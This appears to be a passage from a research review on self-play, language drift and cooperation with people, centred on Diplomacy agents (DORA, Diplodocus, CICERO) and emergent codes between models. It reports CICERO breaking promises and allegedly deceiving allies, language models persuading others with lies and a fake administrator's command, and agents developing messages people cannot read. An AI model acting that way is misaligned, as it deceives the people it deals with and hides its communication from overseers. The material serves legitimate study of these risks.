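The test with sibling runs is close to a cross-play comparison because it checks whether models trained separately from one pretrained model can understand each other. For both Llama and Gemma, sibling runs understood each other less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. But the supervised runs had an advantage because they had all imitated the same worked solutions. Qwen's runs understood each other better after reinforcement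 learning, so separate training doesn't always make models less able to understand each other.

The experiment involved a single agent with no partner. A partner that didn't learn might have misread "the cost of the dog" and lost points for the pair, which would have discouraged the model from using the phrase. A partner that learned alongside the model could have adopted the phrase too. The results can't show which effect would be stronger in cooperative self-play.

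### Conventions that people can follow

The text that models write for people can also change. Sullivan and Koller give an example of a style that users associate with Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. This is an anecdote, and the cause of the style is unclear, but it suggests that drift isn't confined to private reasoning.

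But unusual language isn't always worse. People who talk repeatedly about the same things develop shortcuts, so "the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building" becomes "the patio". Language models don't readily do this on their own, and *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) concludes that prompting is not a practical way to make them do it. Prompted models could shorten their messages a lot, but they kept changing the words, so the partner had no consistent wording to learn.

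Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models to form such shortcuts through simulated games. A speaker and a listener see the same four pictures, and the speaker describes one for the listener to pick out. Each picture comes up five times, and both players can see everything that has happened so far.

At each turn, the speaker model wrote four descriptions, and the listener model guessed from each. Training taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that was longer or had failed. Training never compared a description with those from earlier turns, so it didn't directly reward the speaker for becoming briefer as the game went on. The speaker could still learn to become briefer because short descriptions work better once the listener has seen longer ones.

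Vaduguru's team then tested the speaker with human listeners. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to models that didn't adapt. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because the word didn't help tell two pictures apart.

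Both parts of the training goal, success and brevity, mattered. When the team rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

These conventions probably stayed readable for two reasons. The listener model didn't change while the speaker was learning, so the speaker couldn't teach it a private code. Each shortcut also comes from a fuller description that the human partner saw earlier in the same game. But a convention that self-play trains into a model's weights, like the reversed proposals, can appear in the first game with a stranger, who has no way to know where it came from.

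Vaduguru and colleagues say their method needs no additional human-produced data, but human writing did help prepare the models. The listener for the photographs learned from human-written captions, and both tangram models learned from people's descriptions in similar games. Nobody showed the models how to form a shortcut, though, so they learned that from the simulated games.

### Codes between models

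Models can also invent codes that people can't read, perhaps with only a prompt. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) introduces BabelTele, a method that prompts models to devise compact encodings for other models to read, without predefined symbols or rules. If pretrained models can already do this, such codes may not be very improbable under the anchor policy, at least when the task tightly limits message length. A KL penalty would then do less to discourage them.

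*GlossoGen* (2026) studies agents in an emergency-response task in which they have different information and a limited message budget. With a tight budget and a "postmortem" stage, sufficiently capable models developed new languages with productive grammar. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models too weak to invent one themselves. A model could therefore do well with unfamiliar AI partners while using a language that no person understands.

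No study found so far follows a model's messages through a long course of cooperative self-play. The closest evidence is that the cooperative model's vocabulary held steady over Liao and colleagues' ten rounds, while OMAR's small models produced garbled messages without safeguards. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that concepts with no human equivalent could spread and stabilize among interacting agents and be only partly visible in what the agents write. They also offer a plan for research.

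To measure drift directly, researchers could save the model at intervals during self-play and give each saved version's messages to a copy of that version, to the original model and to people. If the copies understood the messages better over time while the original model and people understood them less, the messages would have drifted, even if they still looked like ordinary English.

### The case for giving up human language

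Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that agents shouldn't have to use human language with each other, because it is a poor fit for how language models work. A model represents its situation as a long list of continuous numbers and turns this list into a message made of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many different lists lead to the same message, so the receiver can't recover the original. Over many exchanges, they argue, the errors accumulate and the agents' understanding of the task diverges.

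Agents lose information when they put their internal states into language, but this matters only if the partner needed what was lost. In Deal or No Deal, a player can state the value of a book, a hat and a ball in one short sentence, and more detail about its internal state wouldn't improve the division. The argument that this loss hurts coordination is stronger for tasks with a lot to communicate, such as describing a scene in detail. Zhou and colleagues argue from theory and don't measure how much of agents' trouble with coordination comes from language.

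Some systems already pass a model's stored internal computations directly to another model instead of using words. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), agents that bypass human language can exchange far more than the tens of bits per second it carries, but a third party can no longer read the exchange. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the message's content reached the other model. The paper cites an audit that separated the benefit of receiving any message from the benefit of its specific content, and found that these effects could be positive in a model of one size and negative in another.

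This is different from drift. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that they look for ways to share a pretrained model's existing representations, whereas emergent languages come from training agents together. Designers who use these methods choose to give up readable messages, but in self-play they could lose them unintentionally.

### Certified vocabularies

Schoenegger and colleagues prefer to keep ordinary words and check that agents use them the same way. In their example, a policy agent tells another agent to flag "high-risk" cases. If one takes the term broadly and the other narrowly, neither will notice the mismatch.

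To certify a term, both agents judge whether it applies to each of a series of shared examples, and a public record stores their answers. Suppose they both give a definite answer in k cases and contradict each other in c of them. The method uses c and k to calculate an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, at a chosen level of confidence, and certifies the term if the bound is low enough. With a maximum rate of 5% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons even if the agents never contradict each other. The agents then use only certified terms for important decisions, and repeat the test periodically.

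In simulations with six colour terms, moderate drift raised disagreement to 7.4%, and restricting the agents to certified terms cut it to 2.1%. When the agents' meanings were random, the restriction cut disagreement from 40.7% to 1.8%, but in 95 of 100 runs no terms were certified, so the agents had none to use. In a test with fine-tuned language models that moderated content, the method reduced disagreement by 51%.

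The method assumes that agents answer the test honestly. It also compares the agents only with each other, so if two copies had both come to use "hats" to mean books, they would agree on every example and the term would pass. To catch the swap, the test would have to replace one of the copies with a person or a model that had taken no part in the training.

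## What did Diplomacy without messages show about training without human data?

Self-play can make an agent a poor partner for people even if the agent never writes anything, as experiments in Overcooked showed. The best large-scale evidence comes from a version of Diplomacy that bans messages. An agent in this version has no language that could drift, so any trouble it has with people must come from its moves.

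### Seven powers and 34 supply centres

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and can build more units by capturing more centres. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

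On each turn, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support. Another player's unit can provide that support, which is why alliances matter.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's share of the points is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 12, 12 and 10 centres, their scores are about 37%, 37% and 26%. The seven scores always add to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%. Two neighbours can still gain together at a third player's expense, so Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, not a cooperative one.

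Players call messages "press", so the version without them is called no-press Diplomacy. As Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *No Press Diplomacy*, people still communicate through their orders. Supporting a neighbour's unit can propose an alliance, and sending units to Switzerland can propose a draw. Where the rules allow invalid orders, Russia might "support" an impossible move from Paris to London to suggest that France attack England. These signals are conventions, and a player who didn't know them would think the orders were wasted.

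### How DORA learned

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, the first agent to learn the seven-player game without data from human play. DORA started from random play and controlled all seven powers in its training games.

A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to check, so DORA used two neural networks to narrow the search. A proposal network suggested up to 50 promising sets of orders per player each turn, and a value network estimated each player's final score from a position. A procedure called regret matching then had the players choose among the candidates 256 times. After each choice, it calculated how much better each candidate would have done than the player's current mix. It added up these differences, called regrets, and used the candidates with the highest totals more often. The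 average of these choices approximates an equilibrium for that turn.

DORA usually played from this equilibrium and sometimes tried a random candidate. Training then moved the value of the current position, V(s), towards the average value of the positions that the equilibrium would lead to:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + γ · average of V(s′)).

Here s′ is the next position, r is any reward received on reaching it, α is the size of the update, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The proposal network learned to suggest the orders used in the equilibrium.

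Good orders can be so rare that the proposal network never suggests them. In one game against a person, only two of Austria's more than 4 million possible sets of orders could drive out a French army, and the agent had considered neither. To find such orders, Bakhtin and colleagues took good candidates, randomly changed the orders of units near each other, and added to them the new set that did best against the current equilibrium.

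### Superhuman with two players, average with seven

DORA's first test was a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, to which the guarantees for zero-sum games apply. Five top players, including the one ranked first on a major Diplomacy website, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won 87% of the games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

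Even there, DORA had not reached an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent purely to exploit it, and that agent won about 86% of its games even when DORA searched for extra orders during play. So an agent can beat the best people and still have weaknesses that a specialized opponent can find.

The team placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another in the seven-player game. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier agents, combined a policy learned from human games with a search that looked one turn ahead. The "human-start" agent trained much like DORA, but its networks first learned from human games, and it kept using the original proposals during training.

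| Lone agent | Other six players | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA agent did not do well among six SearchBots, and one SearchBot did not beat six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply weak or simply strong. Even two DORA agents from separate runs did badly together. SAD agents failed in the same way in Hanabi, but Diplomacy is a far larger game with mixed motives.

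Skill can make up for some of this. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an agent from Paquette's team that only imitated human play, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

### Why two good players can fail to cooperate

Suppose Germany has an army in Munich, Italy has one in Marseille, and both want to drive a French army out of Burgundy. Either can attack with the other's support, but they fail if both attack without support or if both offer support and neither attacks.

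Either arrangement is an equilibrium, like driving on the left or the right, and separate training runs may settle on different ones. Players make many such choices in a game, including larger ones about whom to trust in the opening. If an outsider guesses wrong, its own attacks fail while the other players continue to coordinate theirs, possibly against it.

Starting from human games can lead an agent to make choices more like people's, but further self-play can undo this. In games with six SearchBots, the score of the agent that started from human games fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. When training could also change the proposals, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. In Deal or No Deal, GPT-3.5's score with people similarly peaked before training ended.

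### piKL, or planning with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) addressed this drift in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their method, piKL, uses an anchor policy τ that imitates people whenever the agent plans a turn. For each player, it takes up to 30 likely sets of orders from a policy trained on human games. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates how combinations of these orders would turn out.

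The search then runs many rounds of imagined choices. For each action a, it keeps an average Q(a) of the estimated score against what the other players have chosen so far. In the next round, the player chooses a with probability proportional to

exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)],

where λ is the weight on human play and κ is a number that shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is close to zero, the probability is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same formula as for a language model with a KL penalty.

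Suppose people in some position support their ally 80% of the time and attack the ally 20% of the time. The search estimates a final score of 0.20 for supporting and 0.25 for attacking. With λ = 0.1, the odds of attacking are (0.2/0.8) · e^(0.05/0.1), or about 0.41, so the player attacks 29% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the odds are (0.2/0.8) · e^(0.05/0.01), or about 37, and the player attacks 97% of the time.

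The anchor also applies to the choices the agent imagines the other players making. This matters because an attack may look profitable only if the ally responds in a way no person would. Human data therefore affects both the agent's own preferences and its predictions of other players.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. In Diplomacy, D is 1, so λ = 0.1 allows a divergence of up to 10 nats. A policy within that limit could always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 turns, so the theorem alone doesn't ensure human-like play.

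All the opponents in the experiments were programs. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it played slightly better and predicted orders slightly more accurately than search without an anchor. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and the human-start agent predicted 37.8%.

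### Many kinds of player

Using a single λ means modeling every player as equally close to the anchor, though some people plan much more carefully than others. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead used DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), which draws a new λ from a range of values for each player in every round of the search. Higher values represent players who rely more on human habits and focus less on gaining points.

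During play, the agent modeled the players by drawing λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, but it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, if one action is worth a tenth of a percentage point more than another, its relative probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The anchor therefore had little direct influence on which of its candidate actions the agent chose, and mainly served to predict the other players. On the opening turn, the agent used higher values of λ to play more like people do.

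With networks trained only on human games, DiL-piKL did no better against a population of other agents than search without an anchor. Results improved when Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL in self-play, a method they call RL-DiL-piKL. The training loop is close to DORA's, but it uses DiL-piKL instead of regret matching on every turn and starts with networks trained to imitate humans. The value network then learns what a position is worth if everyone continues in a strong but roughly human way.

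The anchor came from about 46,000 online games and, unlike DeepSeek's reference model, stayed fixed during training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same approach to Hanabi and also keeps its anchor fixed, to stop the agent from drifting from human conventions.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. They scored 29% and 28% in a population of other agents, compared with 13% for DORA. An agent that started from human play but had no anchor scored 15%, so starting from human play alone explains little of the improvement. However, five of the eight agents in that population used DiL-piKL themselves, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

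### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid people by the hour, not by their results.

DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games. BRBot had learned the best strategy it could find against six players that only imitate people. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the power each player drew. It covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

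| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than any other player who played more than two games. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is clearer, at nearly three times its standard error. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

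Despite its low rank, DORA scored 13%, close to the 14.3% that an average player would get, so self-play without human data produced a roughly average player in this group. But the same method had beaten the best players in the two-player version, where it didn't need allies.

Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while the other two thought it excellent. They were more consistent in their criticism of DORA, which they said attacked too many neighbours at once, often supported the wrong moves, and repeatedly expected a human neighbour not to attack. One expert thought it failed to allow for people's desire for revenge.

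### What the human games contributed

DORA and Diplodocus played under the same rules, and neither sent messages. The gap between them most likely comes from what Diplodocus had learned from people about strategy, since it can't come from one agent writing better English. The two agents also differed in their search method and in how they explored new orders, which may explain part of the gap. BRBot's score suggests that any reasonable model of human play helps a lot, even when used in a simple way.

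The tournament tested only one agent trained without human data, and that agent had used ordinary self-play, so the result does not prove that human games are necessary. Nobody entered an agent trained with Other-Play, off-belief learning or a varied pool of partners. Bakhtin and colleagues note that such methods had worked in simpler settings, but agents trained with them had not yet competed with people in large games of this kind. Diplodocus used tens of thousands of human games, and the tournament doesn't show how many an agent needs.

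A pretrained language model might need fewer human games, because it starts with some knowledge of how people behave and perhaps of Diplomacy itself. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. They report that it beat CICERO, Meta's later Diplomacy agent, in no-press games using only 1.5% as much training data, a figure they estimated partly from computing hardware. But DipNet generated the training games and served as the anchor, and piKL supplied the action values. DipLLM therefore still depended on task-specific human data, because DipNet had learned from human games.

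A high score in Diplomacy shows that an agent could predict people and win their help when it needed it. Unlike a high score in a cooperative game, it doesn't show that those people benefited from playing with the agent. When Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, the six people at the table averaged about 12% each, less than the 14.5% they averaged with DORA.

Finally, players never had to make a promise, explain a plan or understand a sentence. An anchor on moves can keep an agent's alliances recognizable to people, but that doesn't show whether an anchor on words would keep its messages honest or clear. One of the experts said Diplodocus-High seemed to put little effort into cooperation, a style that many strong no-press players share but that "will not hold up in press games", where players exchange messages.

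## What does CICERO show?

In 2022, Meta built CICERO, an agent that exchanges messages with other players in Diplomacy, by adding a language model to the kind of planning that Diplodocus used. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) reports that CICERO scored well above the average player in an online league. Self-play trained only CICERO's strategy. The agent learned to write messages from human text, including nearly 13 million messages from Diplomacy games, so it is not an example of self-play alone producing a language agent that cooperates with people.

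### One turn, step by step

Suppose CICERO is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England. It proposes a truce so that England can focus on Russia and France can focus on Italy. England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

CICERO first uses a network trained on human games to estimate how likely each player is to choose each set of orders. The network's inputs are the board, the recent orders and CICERO's conversations. CICERO keeps the 35 most likely sets of orders for each player.

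These predictions become the anchor for piKL, the planning method that weighs expected score against human habits. CICERO runs it separately with each of the other six players because conversations are private. If CICERO and Austria have secretly agreed to attack Italy, Italy's predicted orders shouldn't depend on that agreement. In the example, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel.

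The planning step also makes CICERO harder to mislead. In a different position, a network that only imitated people gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then sent England the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing. The network then gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium instead. People usually write such a message only after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat it as a sign of one. piKL corrects for this by lowering the probability of moves that would hurt the player making them.

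CICERO then combines its six predictions and chooses the set of orders a with the highest value of

expected score of a + 0.003 · ln τ(a),

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what CICERO has said, but only slightly. Suppose people in its position would keep a promise 60% of the time and break it in a particular way 1% of the time. The difference between the two is worth 0.003 · ln 60, or about 0.012, so CICERO will break the promise if it expects to gain more than 1.2 percentage points of the final score.

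CICERO, playing France, moves its fleet back as agreed with England and begins to move its armies away from the coast. If England had replied with hostility, CICERO would have attacked. If England had asked it to leave Kiel and Holland as well, CICERO would have withdrawn the fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving both provinces would expose it to attack.

CICERO next turns the plan into an "intent", a list of orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. Its own orders are the ones it currently plans to play. For the other player, it picks the orders that would help CICERO most from those that are reasonably likely under both piKL and a model of what people propose in conversation. The intent also covers the next turn, but those orders come from imitating people instead of from planning.

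The language model then writes a message that fits the intent. For example, if CICERO is playing England and plans to ship an army to Belgium, it might ask France to support the move, but if it plans to help France move into Belgium instead, it offers support.

Finally, the message goes through several filters. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected about 53% of the messages they checked. Another filter rejects messages that make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates how the recipient would react and removes some of the messages that would lower CICERO's expected score, such as one that warns a neighbour of an attack. CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest orders at the end of the turn.

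### What came from people and what came from self-play

Meta licensed records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with 12,901,662 messages in total. CICERO's language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, trained on general internet text before it learned from these messages.

| Component | Human games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting orders from the board and conversations | Yes | No |
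| Judging positions and suggesting further orders | Yes, as a starting point and anchor | Yes |
| Predicting what people propose | Yes | No |
| Writing messages | Yes | No |
| Filtering out nonsense | Yes, with artificial errors and experts' labels | No |
| Deciding whether to write to a player | Yes, plus hand-written rules | No |

The records contained messages and orders but not intents, so Bakhtin's team had to infer the intents. A player's actual orders didn't reliably show what they had intended when writing a message, because they might have lied or changed plans afterward. The team therefore trained a network to predict the orders that each message implied. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely the next turn was to bring a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They also cut off each conversation at the message being interpreted and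 added a fake agreement between the players. On 194 test messages, the network's predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

Self-play trained CICERO's networks for evaluating positions and suggesting orders. The copies of CICERO that played each other exchanged no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. But players who talk coordinate their moves. If Germany privately agrees to support a French attack on either Ruhr or Munich, its support will match France's move, even though outsiders don't know which province they chose.

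To account for this, the team used an anchor that covers all seven players' orders together. If a is the full set of orders and aᵢ is player i's part of it, the policy is proportional to

τ(a) · exp[(Q₁(a₁) + … + Q₇(a₇))/λ],

where Qᵢ is player i's expected score and λ is the weight on human play. Because the anchor τ comes from human games, matching orders such as Germany's and France's keep a high probability even though the network never sees the conversations behind them. The actual training used a cheaper approximation of this formula and kept the anchor fixed.

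Against six programs that coordinated their orders, an agent scored 55% with the resulting value network and 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method, which treats players as independent. In a population of agents that did not coordinate, it scored 22% with the first network and 26% with the second. Self-play had therefore trained the network to judge positions in a game where people make private deals, but its information about those deals came only from the human anchor.

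Copies of CICERO talked to each other in some games during development. The team used those games to find faults and adjust the filters, not to train the language model.

### Forty games in an online league

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022, in a league that allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. However, a high score for CICERO automatically lowers the average of the other six players. CICERO's score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

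CICERO came 10th out of 83 participants by average score, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. It was fourth among the 46 who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The team didn't tell players which games included an AI. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game, and no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed it was an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped CICERO go undetected, and that its mistakes stood out less because people make similar ones. In a test game, CICERO asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the same move.

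These scores can't show how much the messages contributed. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% in its tournament without sending any, although it faced different people. Coordination between players is better evidence. CICERO and another player coordinated a supported move 2.60 times per game, compared with 2.08 if CICERO had kept the orders it planned before each turn's conversations, so talking increased coordination by about a quarter. The people in these games averaged 3.51 such moves per game.

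### Removing parts of CICERO

Bakhtin's team also tested altered versions of CICERO in simulated games, each with one copy of a version against six copies of another agent. The "imitation agent" copies how people move and write but does not plan.

| Lone agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| With a value network from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
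| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages and ignores incoming ones | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The value network trained by self-play added about six points against either kind of opponent. This is the clearest evidence that self-play improved CICERO, and the improvement was in strategy.

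Sending more messages greatly increased CICERO's score against imitation agents, but removing the intents and filters meant to improve the messages did not lower it. In human games, players who exchange many messages tend to be allies. The imitation agents had apparently learned to treat frequent friendly messages as a sign of an alliance, whatever else they said. Copies of CICERO were much harder to influence this way.

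Adding intents improved the messages, according to two expert players on the team who rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. When the model received the intent as well as the game state, the share of messages that matched the agent's plan rose from 83% to 93%, and the share that the experts considered notably good rose from 29% to 37%.

### Did CICERO win by talking?

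*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested how much communication mattered in 24 games, with over 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The people knew in advance that they would face a bot. Players had up to ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Its advantage varied by country. CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but the averages for Italy were 4.1 and 3.9.

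To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the conversations began. They counted a player as persuaded if someone suggested a move that wasn't in the original plan and the player then made it. A program extracted the suggested moves by converting each message into a structured description of who would do what.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
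|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% |

CICERO made suggestions about as often per message as people did, but people followed its suggestions only half as often as they followed each other's. Some of them may have trusted CICERO less because they suspected it was a bot. The original league avoided this problem by not telling players that one of them was a bot. In earlier experiments without messages, Meta's researchers found that some people tried to identify the AI to attack it.

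Players became better at identifying CICERO as a game went on. Their average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The increase is more informative than the final score, because with about four bots among six opponents, a player could score around 0.8 by calling everyone a bot.

In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of CICERO, and only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. The best type of message gained them only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

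Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO relies on strategy more than communication. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that talking was useless. In Meta's simulations, a CICERO that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six that did, almost four points below an equal share. Neither group tested a silent CICERO with people who could still talk to one another, which would show how much of its success with people depended on language.

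### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's messages so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Partly for this reason, they based each message on the orders CICERO planned to give. According to *we need to talk about cicero*, team member Mike Lewis implied on Twitter that CICERO could not deliberately deceive.

*AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) began as a critique of Meta's claim. Park and colleagues studied CICERO's game transcripts and accused it of lying, betrayal and "premeditated deception". In one example, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats, CICERO promised to support England while secretly working with Germany on an attack. Park told Courthouse News that his team had found many cases in which CICERO systematically deceived people.

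Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Meta tried to make each message match CICERO's plan at the time it was sent. The design does not make CICERO keep to that plan or warn a partner when the plan changes. CICERO could therefore promise a partner support, planning to give it, then receive a better offer a minute later and attack that partner.

The design also allows messages that are misleading when sent. One filter removes messages that would give away too much, so CICERO may tell a neighbour about friendly moves but not about a planned attack. Its promises about later turns depend on a model that imitates people, who sometimes lie. Messages can also contradict CICERO's plan. Experts found 20 such messages among 1,013 from an early version, and filtering caught only 65% of them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans were a particular problem because people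 rarely announce an attack honestly, so the language model had few examples to learn from.

Park's example is hard to explain as a change of plan if CICERO was already planning the attack when it made the promise. To find out, researchers would need CICERO's plan at that moment as well as the transcript.

Wongkamjan's team used a program to detect when players broke specific promises. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the program missed betrayals of general promises such as an alliance. People suspected CICERO of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They admitted to lying in 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to each other.

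CICERO probably broke specific promises no more often than the people it played with, which is a low standard in a game where betrayal is normal. "Largely honest" may fairly describe its individual messages about the current turn, but the phrase is misleading about how it treated its allies, because CICERO would abandon an agreement for a small expected gain.

### Language models without Diplomacy training

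Newer language models can play Diplomacy, including its negotiations, without first training on Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes the board in text, lists every legal order and lets models negotiate before each turn. A model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game with it for about $1.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, even though the models had a list of legal orders.

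Changing the prompt made a large difference. Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9% of its units to stay where they were, but only 24.1% after the prompt was rewritten to demand aggressive play. The same prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 out of 10 to 9 out of 10, so its original results had underestimated what it could do without further training.

Better diplomacy didn't always lead to a higher score. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players even as its army grew, but with messages allowed it scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies.

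The team also tested persuasion when every other player considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its relations, using a method the team chose. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these methods, and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much. All the other players were copies of Mistral-Small, so the results may reflect that model's weaknesses more than how persuasion works in general.

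These experiments show that a language model can now negotiate and complete a game of Diplomacy without task-specific human data. They don't show that such a model can match CICERO, because the main test used weak programs as opponents and included no people. The models' pretraining text may have included discussions of Diplomacy strategy.

The experiments also don't test self-play, because none of the models learned from its games. Duffy and colleagues mention Richelieu, an agent that does learn this way, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Beating CICERO or another program wouldn't show that people could work with such an agent. CICERO's score against imitation agents rose by more than half when it simply sent more messages.

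### Dialogue self-play remains untested

CICERO is good evidence for combining self-play with human data. It learned to negotiate from human games, which also kept its strategy compatible with other players. Self-play made its judgement of positions better than human games alone could. But Bakhtin's team didn't try using self-play to improve CICERO's messages without human dialogues, so the results don't show that this would fail.

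The CICERO team had reasons not to train dialogue through self-play. Simulating conversations took a lot of compute, agents in earlier work had drifted away from English, and DORA had played poorly with people even in games without messages. But GPT-3.5's gains in cooperative Deal or No Deal show that self-play can work with people without a theoretical guarantee.

Bakhtin and colleagues also argue that practising with varied partners, which worked in Overcooked, can't cover the many codes a language allows. This objection is weaker for a pretrained model, which already favours English. CICERO's language model was also pretrained, but the team did not test a version that wasn't trained on the Diplomacy messages.

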